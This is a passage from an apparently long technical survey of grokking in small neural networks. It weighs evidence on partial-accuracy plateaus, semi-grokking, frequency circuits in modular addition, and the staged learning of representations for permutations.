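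The output layer, which converts the network's internal results into logits, contributed most to memorising. The attention layer and the first layer after it then gained influence as the general circuit began to form. The number embeddings gained influence late, and their influence kept rising slightly while that of every other layer fell. Eichin and colleagues concluded that the middle layers learn the main computation first, and the embeddings and output layer then align with it. If so, the last phase finishes the general circuit as well as removing the memorised answers.

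They tested this by copying the middle layers of the finished network into a new network with otherwise random parameters. The new network generalised within 200 steps, without memorising first. With middle layers from step 1,539, which was 400 steps before the end, it also generalised quickly, though its final accuracy was slightly lower. When they instead put the finished outer layers into earlier versions of the network, predictions improved. The earlier middle layers must therefore have contained a usable but unfinished computation.

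This is further evidence against chance, because a network still searching at random would have had little worth copying. How strong it is depends on how far test accuracy had already risen at the training step the layers were copied from. The influence scores are not designed to give causal explanations, so the copying experiments are better evidence.

### Abrupt changes inside the network

Some internal changes are abrupt. Pearce and colleagues trained a network with 24 neurons on addition modulo 67, and its test loss plateaued briefly at about step 45,000. When the loss improved again, the neurons for one frequency began to "snap" into their final arrangement. In Nanda and colleagues' main network, the weights concentrated on a few frequencies slowly at first, then quickly during cleanup.

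On the parity task of Pearce and colleagues, most weights changed smoothly, but test performance improved suddenly when weight decay removed the last weights on the irrelevant digits. The general solution could already have been nearly complete by then, with a few leftover weights causing errors.

None of these changes is evidence of luck. Slow growth can become rapid when factors strengthen one another or when a final obstacle disappears. "Steady" should mean that the general solution builds up continuously, even if its rate varies and it sometimes reverses. Pearce and colleagues found training settings in which a network starts to generalise, switches to memorising and then generalises again.

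### What smooth growth shows

Some smoothness is guaranteed because gradient descent makes small changes. With the learning rate of 0.001 that Nanda and colleagues used, a typical update moves each parameter by at most about 0.001, so no circuit could appear in a single step. Even a random walk would look smooth up close as it approached the general solution.

The progress measures show progress beginning soon after memorising and continuing for about 8,000 epochs before the jump, without batch noise. A random walk should advance and fall back, with clear progress only near the end. The measures could also have shown no progress, since excluded loss showed none in the run without weight decay. Shah was therefore right to concede in 2023 that the general solution grows smoothly.

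Chance still matters at the start of training. The initial parameters affect when a parity network succeeds, and modular addition runs from different starting points settle on different key frequencies. Nanda and colleagues also acknowledged that they had no general way to predict when the jump would come. Chance may therefore influence which version of the general solution a network learns and how long it takes, even if the network then builds that solution steadily.

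However, steady growth does not rule out intermediate circuits. Restricted and excluded loss are both calculated using the key frequencies of the finished network, so they can only track the circuit that remains at the end of training. Suppose that at epoch 5,000 the network also used a wave with k = 20, which later disappeared. Restricted loss would leave this wave out, and excluded loss would count it as part of the memorising circuit. The same would largely apply to a partly general rule that did not consist of a few waves.

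The main network's embeddings contained six strong frequencies, but later layers made significant use of only five. The sixth is a small hint of an abandoned circuit, though it might never have done anything useful. Nanda and colleagues also tried a version of excluded loss that doesn't require knowing the final frequencies. They removed each of the 56 possible frequencies in turn and took the largest resulting loss. The curves were broadly similar to those for the usual excluded loss. This makes an important temporary frequency less likely, but the test could still miss a rule that applies only in one region of the table, like one of Pope's bands.

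Eichin and colleagues found a structure that changed during training. Soon after the network memorised the training data, a training example strongly influenced predictions whose answers differed from its own by a multiple of about 2. Later, this pattern shifted continuously towards longer cycles. A measure based only on the final frequencies could miss such a change. But the early pattern describes which examples influence one another. It doesn't show that the network had a rule that got some unseen sums right.

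Sparse parity also shows that a general solution can grow steadily without a partly general rule coming first. A network that uses only two of the three relevant positions does no better than chance, so there is no partial rule of that kind to learn on the way. In the simplified network of Barak and colleagues, all three relevant weights grow together, and midway through training the network has a weak version of the final rule along with a lot of noise.

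## What plateaus at partial test accuracy show

Some networks begin to grok but stall partway, answering half or four-fifths of the unseen pairs correctly for millions of epochs. Such a plateau could come from a partly general rule, or from a weak general circuit competing with a lookup table.

### The semi-grokking experiment

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how neural networks work internally, credits the efficiency theory of Varma and colleagues with predicting semi-grokking. This gives the theory slightly too much credit, because it also allowed for one of the two circuits to dominate completely near the critical dataset size.

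Semi-grokking is hard to observe. Networks grok very slowly near the critical size, which is far below the 30–50% of the table that Nanda and colleagues used when they saw grokking. The critical size also varies with a network's starting point. Varma and colleagues therefore trained many networks on datasets slightly larger than their estimate of the typical critical size. They hoped that a few would happen to have an unusually inefficient general circuit or an unusually efficient memorising one, making the two circuits equally efficient.

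The experiment covered 20 dataset sizes from 1,500 to 2,050 pairs (12–16% of the table for addition modulo 113), with runs from ten starting points at each size. At least 6 of the 200 runs ended in clear semi-grokking. In one example, test accuracy spiked several times and then settled at 83%, while training loss kept fluctuating within a fixed range. The paper does not explain the spikes or the fluctuations. Many other runs stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs, or passed through several plateaus, before generalising fully.

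Even the six may not have been final states. Varma and colleagues guessed that, with more training, many of the semi-grokking runs would have generalised fully, and many of the runs that never generalised would have generalised at least partly.

They also examined one hand-picked run in detail, with 1,532 training pairs. Test accuracy rose to about 55% at epoch 8 million and stayed there for 10 million epochs, some 700 times as long as the main network of Nanda and colleagues took to grok. Then the parameter norm suddenly dropped and accuracy rose to 100%.

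Symmetry can't explain this plateau, because with 12% of the table in the training set, mirror images of training pairs make up only about 12% of the unseen pairs.

### How two circuits can give partial accuracy

In the simulation by Varma and colleagues, test accuracy can only jump from 0 to 100%. Varma told Filan in 2024 that real networks instead pass through accuracies such as 50%. He explained that the generalising circuit is more confident on some inputs, so it overtakes the memorising circuit sooner on those.

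For example, suppose the memorising circuit gives a wrong answer a logit of 1 on every unseen pair, and the general circuit's logit for the correct answer is normally distributed across pairs with a standard deviation of 0.1. The network is right on the pairs where that logit exceeds 1.

| Average generalising logit | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 16% |
| 1.0 | 50% |
| 1.1 | 84% |

None of these accuracies requires a third circuit.

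By the same arithmetic, accuracy stays between 50% and 60% only if the average logit stays between 1.000 and 1.025. A network that was just passing through this narrow range on its way to the general solution would be unlikely to stay there for 10 million epochs. The efficiency theory could explain such a plateau. If strengthening a single circuit brings diminishing returns (κ below 2 in the simulation), a particular mixture of circuits has the lowest total loss, and training should hold the network at that mixture.

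Networks that had ungrokked provide some support for mixtures. As the subset they were retrained on grew, the ratio of their generalising logits to their memorising ones rose steadily across six orders of magnitude, and their final test accuracy rose smoothly. A fixed partly general rule would more naturally produce steps at particular accuracies.

The scores that Varma and colleagues use for the two circuits are least reliable when both are present. In semi-grokking networks, the memorising circuit's logit for the correct answer on training pairs was sometimes strongly negative, which makes no sense for a circuit that has memorised those answers. The team thinks this probably happened because the generalising score included some of the memorising circuit's output.

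Varma also told Filan that, if κ is small enough, a fully grokked network should keep a little memorisation even on a large dataset, so it should do slightly better on training pairs than on unseen ones. He said that this gap exists, and he suggested using the measured efficiencies of the two circuits to predict its size for any dataset. That would test the mixture explanation more strictly than the existence of plateaus does, because the prediction would be a specific number.

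### Repeated plateaus

A stable mixture explains a single plateau, but if a run has several, something must change between them. Varma and colleagues speculate that at each step between plateaus, training strengthens a new general circuit that is more efficient than the previous ones but took longer to learn. Varma told Filan that a network switches between these circuits "in a very discrete manner". He thinks their efficiencies differ enough for each switch to be visible in test accuracy. He took this as a sign that gradient descent does not always find the most efficient solution.

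Under this explanation, the intermediate circuits are less efficient general circuits, not partly general rules. At each plateau, the network would still contain a mixture of a general circuit and a lookup table. The two explanations differ only in whether the general circuit stays the same from one plateau to the next. A series of separate replacements somewhat resembles Pope's mergers, but his earlier stages are right on only part of the table.

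The main evidence for a succession of circuits is that the parameter norm dropped in the run with 1,532 pairs, which shows that the network became more efficient just as its accuracy rose. The same circuit might instead have shed useless parameters. Varma and colleagues suggested that this happened early in another run. A sudden drop after 10 million epochs on a plateau fits a replacement better, but this is a single, hand-picked run.

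A large step in accuracy may not require a large difference in efficiency between circuits. In the simulation, with κ = 1.2, the best weight for a circuit is proportional to P⁻³, where P is the parameter norm it needs at a weight of 1. In the example above, raising accuracy from 55% to 99% requires raising the average generalising logit from about 1.01 to 1.23 times the memorised one. A new general circuit with a P about 6% lower would be enough. Nobody has measured these quantities in a semi-grokking network, so the 6% figure is only an illustration.

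A step in accuracy may not reflect a step inside the network, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, also warns. One steadily growing general circuit could produce several plateaus if its logits were consistently higher on some groups of pairs than on others. Suppose its average logit is 0.3 higher on half of the unseen pairs than on the other half, and the standard deviation within each half is 0.05. While the higher average climbs from 1.1 to 1.2, accuracy stays at about 50%, because the network gets nearly all of the higher half right and nearly all of the lower half wrong. This would not explain the sudden drop in parameter norm, but it might explain plateaus in other runs.

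*Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* interprets repeated plateaus as repeated shifts between memorising and generalising circuits. This interpretation is harder to reconcile with the efficiency theory, which gives no reason for a network to settle at one mixture of the two and later at another if each circuit's efficiency stays constant.

### Other experiments with limited data

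The same work also replicated semi-grokking by training seven sizes of one-layer transformer on 2,000 to 4,000 pairs from the table for addition modulo 113, with 11 starting points for each combination. The widest networks, with a hidden size of 64, reached nearly perfect test accuracy with 3,000 pairs, while the narrowest, with a hidden size of 32, needed 4,000. For every network size, there was a range of about 1,000 pairs just below the amount needed in which the networks memorised their training pairs and later reached partial test accuracy on average.

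On these figures, semi-grokking is much more common than 6 runs in 200. But most results are averages over starting points, so an average of 50% could mean that half the networks generalised fully and the others didn't generalise at all. The clearest evidence is a single run with a hidden size of 32 and 3,000 pairs, which showed partial accuracy.

*Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024) reports a sharper boundary. At the critical dataset size, its networks took about 3,500 steps to generalise on modular addition, and with more data this fell to about 500. Below the critical size, they only memorised. But because the delay grows quickly as data become scarce, a network that appears unable to generalise may just be slow. Some of Varma and colleagues' networks generalised only after more than 10 million epochs.

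The amount of data a network needs also depends on the modulus. Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares* that the threshold fell from 33% of the table at modulus 47 to 20% at modulus 211, although the number of pairs rose from about 730 to about 8,900. A critical dataset size therefore holds only for a particular task and network.

*Controlling Grokking with Nonlinearity and Data Symmetry* (2024) removed one of each mirrored pair (a + b and b + a) from the table for addition modulo 53, and test accuracy stopped at 85% after grokking. The network could not have reached this accuracy by swapping the numbers in pairs it had seen, because the table no longer contained their mirror images. Removing the mirror images also roughly halved the amount of data. Raising the modulus to 75 restored the number of pairs, and accuracy improved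 substantially but stayed below 100%. Lack of data therefore probably explains much of the shortfall, although the higher modulus also changed the task.

### When accuracy falls again

A network's test accuracy can also fall to a partial level after grokking. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) trained two networks for far longer than usual, one on 1,000 images of handwritten digits and the other on modular addition. Both grokked, and much later their test accuracy collapsed while training accuracy stayed perfect. Prakash and Martin call this anti-grokking. Unlike in ungrokking, the training set never changed.

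They describe both collapses as a return to chance, but accuracy in the main digit run, which had no weight decay, fell to about 50%, well above the 10% expected from guessing. *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025), an earlier paper from the same project, reports that with weight decay, accuracy dipped slightly and then levelled off.

*Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (Prakash and Martin, 2026) links the collapse to "correlation traps", abnormally strong components of a weight matrix that remain after its entries are randomly shuffled, which should destroy its structure. The traps appeared only in the late phase, and there were more of them without weight decay, where accuracy also fell further. In the digit network, one layer had developed patterns shaped like particular digits. A network in this state gets only some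 unseen images right because its general solution has deteriorated, so partial test accuracy does not have to mean that a network has learned a partly general rule.

The collapse on modular addition also qualifies Shah's report that grokked networks did not lose their ability to generalise while the dataset stayed the same. It is not strong evidence for random wandering, because the network's weights changed in a specific way when it lost that ability. The run with 1,532 pairs may have begun a similar collapse. Its test loss rose again at epoch 32 million, long after it had reached full accuracy, and Varma and colleagues did not know why.

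### How to tell the explanations apart

Test accuracy can't distinguish a mixture from a partly general rule. Ordinary addition, without wrapping round, is correct for 6,441 of the 12,769 pairs, or just over half. A network trained on 1,532 pairs that used this rule where it works and a lookup table that ignores order everywhere else would score about 56%, almost exactly the height of the plateau in the detailed run. Nothing suggests that the network did this, but if it had, a plot of which pairs it got right would have shown a filled triangle.

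It would also help to know each pair's margin, which is the correct answer's logit minus the highest other logit. In the simplest mixture, margins should form a single cluster around zero, whereas a partly general rule should produce two clusters, one well above zero and one well below it. A single cluster would therefore be good evidence against a partly general rule. Two clusters would not prove that there is such a rule, since a general circuit that is more confident on some groups of pairs could also produce them.

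The wrong answers at a plateau can also help show whether a memorising circuit causes them. If it does, they should largely match the answers that the same network gave just after memorising, and they should often repeat answers that it saw in training with one of the same two numbers. As in modular division, such repeats are always wrong and can push accuracy below chance. When Gu and colleagues trained networks on tables of order 97 that shared this property but had no rule to learn, accuracy on unseen pairs ended below 0.14%, against about 1% for guessing. With 12% of the addition table in the training set, random errors would repeat an answer from the same row or column about 23% of the time, so a much higher rate would point to memorisation.

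We can also test whether a network at a plateau already has features good enough for full accuracy. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) fitted a separate output layer to a network's internal features, using only the training pairs. In all 20 of their main runs on addition modulo 31, the new output layer reached 90% accuracy on unseen pairs more than 3,000 updates before the network itself did. Those runs did not involve semi-grokking, and they used an unusual training method in which every step has a fixed length. If the same test gave nearly perfect accuracy during a 55% plateau, the features would already support the whole task, and the problem would be how the network weighs them. If the refitted network also stopped at about 55%, a partly general rule would become more plausible.

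*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) found hidden structure of this kind in small networks trained on modular addition with so many wrong labels that they scored only 0.40%. Idealised networks built from the wave phases in their weights scored 95.8%. Some of that improvement must come from the idealisation, which supplies clean waves that the real networks lacked. Still, networks with low accuracy can contain a good deal of general structure.

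A network can also learn a partly general rule while its accuracy stays close to zero. Gu and colleagues trained networks on a table with 64 possible answers, in which part of each answer followed a simple rule and the rest came from a random table. When trained on 20% of the table, the median network gave the exact answer for only 1.7% of unseen pairs, but it placed 94.8% in the correct half of the possible answers. With 30%, exact accuracy was 88.2%. These networks had learned a partial rule before the full answer, and measuring only exact accuracy would not have revealed this. However, the task was built from separable parts, and addition modulo a prime has no such parts.

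None of these tests would show whether a step between plateaus is a switch from one general circuit to another. To test that, researchers would need to compare the key frequencies before and after the step. If the frequencies stay the same and only their overall strength increases, a single general circuit is probably becoming stronger relative to the lookup table. If a new set replaces the old one, Varma's succession of circuits is the better explanation. If the old frequencies remain and another joins them, the network may be adding a component to an existing circuit.

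## Whether the general solution is itself learned in parts

A general circuit built from several waves could grow all its waves together or one at a time. For modular addition, the evidence suggests that the waves grow over the same long period. Networks trained on permutations learn one useful part of the solution tens of thousands of epochs before the rest.

### Five frequencies in one network

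At each point in the training of their main network, Nanda and colleagues fitted the logits as a weighted sum of five cosine waves, one for each key frequency. They report that every wave's weight grew smoothly, with bends in the curves that match the phases of training. They also repeated the excluded-loss measurement with one frequency removed at a time, and those curves bend in the same way. If the waves had grown strictly one after another, the bends should have been staggered. The five waves therefore probably grew over much the same period, though they may have started at different times or grown at different speeds, and the evidence comes from only one run.

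In the finished network, the five frequencies are largely separate. Of the 512 neurons in the layer before the output, 433 respond mainly to a single frequency, 44 of them to k = 14. Each group of neurons contributes to the logits almost entirely at its own frequency. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the logits significantly raised the loss.

Networks can use different sets of waves. When Nanda and colleagues trained on 80% of the table, the network used two key frequencies, while networks trained with mild dropout used eight or nine. A network can also have spare waves. In *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, Rangamani (2025) found that a recurrent network, which reads its inputs one at a time, tolerated losing individual frequencies but got much worse as more were removed.

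### How far one frequency gets

The following figures are calculated rather than measured. They give the gap between the correct answer's logit and the highest logit among the wrong answers, assuming perfect waves on addition modulo 113.

| Frequencies | Lead with amplitude 1 each | Lead with total amplitude 1 | Total amplitude for a lead of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 | about 3,200 |
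| 14, 35 | 0.045 | 0.022 | about 220 |
| 14, 35, 52 | 0.53 | 0.18 | about 28 |
| All five | 2.41 | 0.48 | about 10 |

Any single frequency gives the correct answer the same lead over the highest-scoring wrong answer, 1 − cos(2π/113), because 113 is prime and changing the frequency only rearranges the wrong answers' scores. Adding frequency 35 to frequency 14 moves the highest-scoring wrong answer from 8 away from the correct answer to 16 away.

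A single perfect wave gives the right answer for every pair, but an error of 1% of its amplitude is more than six times the right answer's margin over the next-best answer. The same relative error would be harmless with all five waves.

A strong lone frequency also makes other frequencies more useful. Let α_k be the amplitude of wave k and p(c) the probability that the network gives to answer c. Raising α_k slightly lowers the cross-entropy loss at the rate

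1 − Σ p(c) cos(w_k(a+b−c))

where the sum runs over all 113 answers. If every answer is equally likely, the rate is 1 for every frequency. Now suppose that frequency 14 has grown to an amplitude of 50 and the others are still at zero. The correct answer comes first but has a probability of only about 16%, because the answers closest to it on that wave share most of the rest. The rate for frequency 14 has fallen to about 0.01, since its remaining rivals are answers that it can barely tell apart from the correct one. The rate for frequency 35 is still about 1.

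At that point, a small increase in frequency 35 reduces the loss about 100 times as much as the same increase in frequency 14. On a memorised training pair, both rates are much smaller, but the ratio is the same, because a higher logit for the correct answer reduces the probability of every rival by the same factor. The loss therefore pushes a network with one strong wave to add a second. How quickly the network does so depends on how easily its weights can form another wave.

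### A separate transition for each circuit

In *Grokking, memorization, and generalization*, Kaarel Hänni and Dmitry Vaintrob discuss a mechanism that would give each circuit its own transition, so that the waves would arrive separately. Vaintrob argues that a partly learned circuit attracts further learning. At first the gradient carries little signal about how to build the circuit and is mostly noise. Once the circuit has begun to form, the gradient points clearly towards strengthening it, which lowers the loss, so the circuit grows faster until it is nearly complete and then levels off.

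Vaintrob thinks memorising works similarly. In his view, each memorised example is a tiny circuit that needs roughly one parameter, so it forms quickly. The many small transitions blur into a smooth curve, whereas a general circuit is much larger, so its transition is visible. He and Nina Rimsky plotted the loss for each frequency in one of their modular-addition networks. From very early in training, the frequencies that had started to form became more important, while the others settled at a level where they had little effect. The network learned five frequencies, although its embeddings had room for 12.

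It is harder to explain why the other frequencies stop growing. Vaintrob first suggested that they compete for limited space, but his own network had space left over, and the main network of Nanda and colleagues had even more. A frequency needs two embedding dimensions, one for the cosine and one for the sine, so all 56 distinct frequencies would fit into 112 of that network's 128 dimensions. Vaintrob then suggested that regularisation limits how many frequencies can become strong, and that several half-learned frequencies leave a higher loss than a few fully learned ones. He called this explanation "a bit circular" because it assumes the nonlinear benefit he was trying to explain.

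This discussion is only indirect evidence about grokking as defined here. Vaintrob uses the word for any sudden generalisation, and in most of the networks he and Rimsky studied, generalisation happened long before training accuracy passed 50%. He sees no qualitative difference between learning a general circuit before and after memorisation. He may be right, but a network that has already memorised its data has smaller gradients, which could change the timing. Hänni said he wanted to better understand how several circuits could contribute to the logits more or less independently.

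Later theory partly supports the idea that parts of the general solution grow separately. In *Alternating Gradient Flows*, a network learned waves of different frequencies one at a time, strongest first, but its inputs contained some waves at greater strength than others. In the usual task, each number is a separate symbol and the input contains every frequency at equal strength, so any order must come from something else, such as the random initial weights.

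He and colleagues found that frequencies compete inside each neuron during training. Each neuron ends up with one frequency, but it can differ between neurons, so a layer can develop several at once. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) trained two-layer networks on a generalised form of modular addition. The networks trained on every pair in the table, so they had no unseen pairs to generalise to and could not grok. Each neuron again settled on one frequency, and the neurons were spread almost evenly across all the possible frequencies. The task alone therefore does not force a network to choose only a few.

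*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) attempts to explain why training produces waves and why their frequencies are nearly independent of one another. It focuses on the statistics of the training data that dominate the gradient. If the frequencies are nearly independent early on, each can grow at its own rate from its own random start. They can't stay independent once one of them dominates the logits, because it then affects how much growth in the others would reduce the loss.

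### Two algorithms for the same sum

Whether a single frequency is a general rule also depends on the algorithm the network uses. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained standard one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59, along with otherwise identical networks whose attention was constant. The constant-attention networks could not use attention to multiply signals from the two inputs.

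The standard transformer used the rotation method, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. The one with constant attention used a method they call the Pizza. It places both numbers on a circle and takes the midpoint between them. For a given sum, all the midpoints lie on one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer from the slice of the circle that contains the midpoint. The Pizza's logit for answer c is

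|cos(w_k(a−b)/2)| × cos(w_k(a+b−c))

The second factor is the Clock's logit. The first factor shrinks this logit when a and b are nearly opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre, where all the slices meet.

Zhong and colleagues tested what each circle contributed by keeping only part of the trained embeddings. With one circle, the Pizza network got 32.8% of all pairs right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between a and b. With three circles, it got 91.4% right, while the Clock network reached 100%. The Pizza network's circles fail on different pairs, so combining them can correct the errors each makes alone.

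A single Pizza circle is therefore a partly general rule in practice. It gets about a third of the table right, and those pairs follow a pattern. In exact arithmetic, the correct answer would still rank first for every pair, because 59 is odd and no two numbers are exactly opposite. But for the most nearly opposite pairs, the correct answer's lead falls from about 0.006 to 0.00015 at amplitude 1, which is small enough for the network's errors to overturn.

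This does not show that the network ever relied on one circle during training, because Zhong and colleagues isolated the circles after training had finished. They conjecture that three main circles form first, three helper circles then form to cover the main circles' weak pairs, and weight decay later removes the helpers' influence. The helpers were still visible in the final embeddings, but by themselves they gave only 16.7% accuracy. If the conjecture is correct, some components are temporary. Researchers could test the conjecture by isolating each circle at successive points in training.

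Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with attention between constant and standard. They report sharp transitions between the Clock and the Pizza as they varied attention strength and network width. Many networks held several imperfect copies of the Pizza in parallel, and some used more complex methods. Because these intermediate cases are separately trained networks with different designs, they show that networks can generalise by various methods, but not that a single network moves from one such method to another during training.

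Explained variance alone can't identify the algorithm a network uses. In the Pizza network, with one circle isolated, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits, but the Clock formula still explained about 75%. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) found a similar overlap in artificial logits from each algorithm, where the waves associated with either one explained 81% of the variance in the other. Zhong and colleagues got better evidence by also measuring how much the correct logit depended on a − b and whether the two inputs had matching gradients.

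### Permutations learned in stages

The clearest evidence of a solution learned in parts comes from work on permutations. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained a network with 128 hidden neurons to compose two permutations of five objects. There are 120 such permutations, which make 14,400 pairs, and the network trained on 40% of the pairs for 250,000 epochs with weight decay.

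Chughtai and colleagues use representations to describe what the network learned. A representation assigns a matrix to every permutation so that multiplying the matrices for two permutations gives the matrix for their composition. The simplest useful one is the sign, which is +1 for a permutation that takes an even number of swaps and −1 for one that takes an odd number. The standard representation assigns a different 4 × 4 matrix to each permutation. A frequency in modular addition is also a representation, which assigns a 2 × 2 rotation matrix to each number.

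The main network used the sign and standard representations, and it learned them at very different times:

| Event | Epoch |
|---|---|
| Network learns the sign representation | About 250 |
| Memorisation ends | About 2,000 |
| Network learns the standard representation | About 50,000 |
| Test loss drops | 87,000–120,000 |

The sign can't solve the task alone, because it only narrows the 120 possible answers to 60. A network that used the sign and otherwise guessed would score 1.7% instead of 0.8%, with a loss of 4.09 instead of 4.79. But the rule for the sign holds on every pair, including unseen ones, so it is a general rule for one property of the answer. In this run, the network learned it before it had finished memorising.

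The sign representation also remains useful in the finished network. When Chughtai and colleagues removed its contribution from the hidden neurons, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 0.0009. Removing the standard representation raised it to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing. The network therefore gets its answers mostly from the standard representation, and the sign representation raises the probability it assigns to them.

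Across 50 runs, networks consistently learned the sign first. They most often ended up with two representations, but some learned more, and they did not learn the larger ones strictly in order of size. Networks learned the sign early even when they never generalised. Some small networks dropped the sign late in training to make room for a larger representation, but they had already generalised by then.

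Another run had two phases of grokking. Test loss first fell when the network could rely on the standard representation. It levelled off while the network learned a second representation, made of 5 × 5 matrices, at about epoch 100,000, then fell again as weight decay continued to remove the memorised solution. The pattern resembles the repeated plateaus of semi-grokking, but in the loss. Either representation gives every permutation its own matrix, so each could in principle solve the whole task. The network added one general circuit to another, without learning a rule that works only in part of the table.

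Networks learned the standard representation more often than the version multiplied by the sign, although Chughtai and colleagues found that the multiplied version performs better for a given parameter norm. Ease of learning, as well as efficiency, must therefore affect which representation a network learns.

### The parts depend on how researchers read the network

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network but reached a different conclusion about its algorithm. They studied 128 networks trained on permutations of five objects and 100 trained on permutations of six. In their account, the networks sort permutations into sets called cosets. For example, sorting the permutations of five objects by where they send object 1 gives five cosets of 24 permutations each. The networks multiply matrices, they argue, only in the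 simple case of the sign.

One set of neurons then tests whether the composed permutation sends object 1 to position 5. Each of the two permutations being composed contributes a number from −4 to 4, depending on its coset, and the two numbers sum to zero exactly when the composed permutation does this. A single neuron also outputs zero for negative totals, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed to distinguish those totals from zero. There are 25 such tests, one for each combination of object and position, and together they identify the permutation.

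More than 99.2% of the neurons showed some concentration on cosets. When Stander and colleagues removed the neurons that did not, accuracy stayed the same in 126 of the 128 five-object networks and fell to 99% and 98% in the other two. They also replaced the function that sets negative totals to zero with one that makes them positive. This lowered the loss, as expected if neurons detect whether two numbers cancel. They argue that the matrix account does not predict this.

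The coset account changes what counts as a part of the general solution. If the network multiplies matrices, the standard representation is one complete general circuit. If it uses cosets, the same weights contain many tests, each of which rules out some answers but doesn't identify the correct one by itself. Chughtai and colleagues' curve for the standard representation would then track many components together.

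Stander and colleagues also looked at when the coset neurons formed. In the run they show, the typical neuron went from almost no concentration on cosets to nearly perfect concentration as test loss approached a low value. In another run, one neuron already responded strongly to one coset at step 100,000, but didn't respond consistently to the rest until about step 130,000. Most of these neurons therefore seem to become precise at around the same time, after a period of being only rough. But a minority could have formed much earlier without affecting the typical value.

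### What to call a lone frequency

Whether these results count against the two-circuit view depends partly on how its supporters classify a single frequency.

If a single frequency counts as an intermediate circuit, the two-circuit view is false for nearly any network that learns its frequencies at different times. But this gives little support to Pope's view, in which narrow rules merge into broader ones. A Clock frequency applies to the whole table from the start, and other frequencies join it without absorbing it. To count it as support, Pope would have to drop the idea that early circuits are narrow, or show that networks use something like a single Pizza circle on the way to the full solution.

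Supporters of the two-circuit view could instead call a lone frequency a weak member of the generalising family. This fits the perfect wave, which ranks every answer correctly, and the suggestion by Varma and colleagues that a network may strengthen a series of general circuits. But efficiency would then vary enormously within the family. On the figures above, one frequency needs about 300 times the total amplitude of all five to achieve the same lead. A lookup table would almost certainly be more efficient than that, so weight decay should favour the table. The theory then couldn't explain a frequency's growth by comparing that frequency alone with the table. It would also have to count a Pizza circle as generalising even though the circle gets two-thirds of the answers wrong.

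Calling it a component avoids this problem, because efficiency then applies to the whole set of waves. This seems the best choice for the Clock, where each wave does part of the computation and becomes more useful when others are present. It also fits the strict definition of a circuit used by Varma and colleagues, since in practice a single wave is too imprecise to do the task alone. But it makes "no intermediate circuits" a much weaker claim, which could be true whether the general circuit forms in one transition or five, and whether or not a half-built version already improves predictions on unseen pairs.

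The sign representation is a harder case for that definition. It runs from the inputs to the logits, and a network can learn it without learning the rest of the solution. It is not a circuit in the strict sense, because it doesn't determine the composed permutation. But it is useful before the network learns the other parts, since it rules out half of the wrong answers on unseen pairs. For permutations, supporters of the two-circuit view can therefore keep their claim only by excluding a rule that generalises perfectly for part of the answer.

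## Whether tasks offer rules that are only partly general

The sign rule for permutations is a partial rule, since it holds on every unseen pair but gives only part of the answer. Shah argued in 2022 that networks grok only when a task has no useful rule between memorising the examples and the true rule. If he was right, networks should not grok tasks with good partial rules, but he noticed a possible counterexample in the simplest task.

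### What swapping the inputs would achieve

The example in the discussion under Pope's post was Lieberum's modular addition run. When the network finished memorising, its accuracy on unseen pairs was already almost 50%, which is about what the swap rule, a + b = b + a, would give by itself. Shah thought the real grokking probably came later, at around step 1,500.

If the training set is a random fraction f of all ordered pairs, a network that has learned only the swap rule should get about a fraction f of the unseen pairs right, because the chance that a pair's mirror image is in the training set is also about f. Pairs such as 20 + 20 have no mirror image, but at modulus 113 they make up less than 1% of the table.

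Most other runs do not match the prediction. In *Exploring Grokking*, a short student report, Hu, Zhou and Yu (2024) trained a transformer on 15% of the table for addition modulo 97. After 25,000 epochs, its accuracy on unseen pairs was still close to zero, not the predicted 15%.

Tan and Huang (2023), in *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint*, tested the swap rule on addition modulo 113, with 30% of the table in the training set. They measured how often the network gave the same answer to a + b and b + a for the training pairs. Once the network has memorised a + b, giving the same answer to both means that it also gets b + a right. Even a lookup table would do this for about 30% of the pairs, because about 30% of the swapped pairs are also in the training set. Tan and Huang found that the network did not learn the swap rule until it grokked, which surprised them because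 they had expected it to learn the easier rule first.

The order of learning changed when they added random noise to the number embeddings during training. The network then learned the swap rule right after it had memorised the training set, and it also generalised sooner. Its accuracy rose in steps. A network that knew only the swap rule would reach about 30% accuracy, which might explain one of these steps. Learning the swap rule can therefore be a separate stage, though it was not one in their standard training.

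Park, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Acceleration of Grokking in Learning Arithmetic Operations via Kolmogorov-Arnold Representation*, report a run that at first seems to support the swap rule. They trained a transformer on 3,000 (32%) of the 9,409 pairs for addition modulo 97. The transformer did not grok within 100,000 steps and finished at 33.5% accuracy. When they added the mirror image of each training pair, it still did not grok, but accuracy reached 53.1%.

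The description doesn't make clear whether these figures cover only unseen pairs or the whole table. If they cover only unseen pairs, the first figure matches the swap rule, but the second is too high for it. If they cover the whole table, both figures make sense, because a plain lookup table would score about 33% and one that also held every mirror image would score about 53%. The second reading seems more likely. It would mean that the first network got only about 2% of unseen pairs right, so it had not learned to ignore order.

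The swap rule helped the second network little with the rest of the task. Its 3,000 pairs and their mirror images came to about 5,000 distinct pairs, but it did not grok. Networks trained on 5,000 randomly chosen pairs did, so mirror images helped much less than new sums. When Park and colleagues started with 5,000 pairs, adding mirror images sped up grokking on average, but with 4,000 the network took about twice as long. A network can also learn addition without mirror images. In *Controlling Grokking with Nonlinearity and Data Symmetry*, the network that stopped at 85% without them generalised fully when the training share rose from 50% to 80%.

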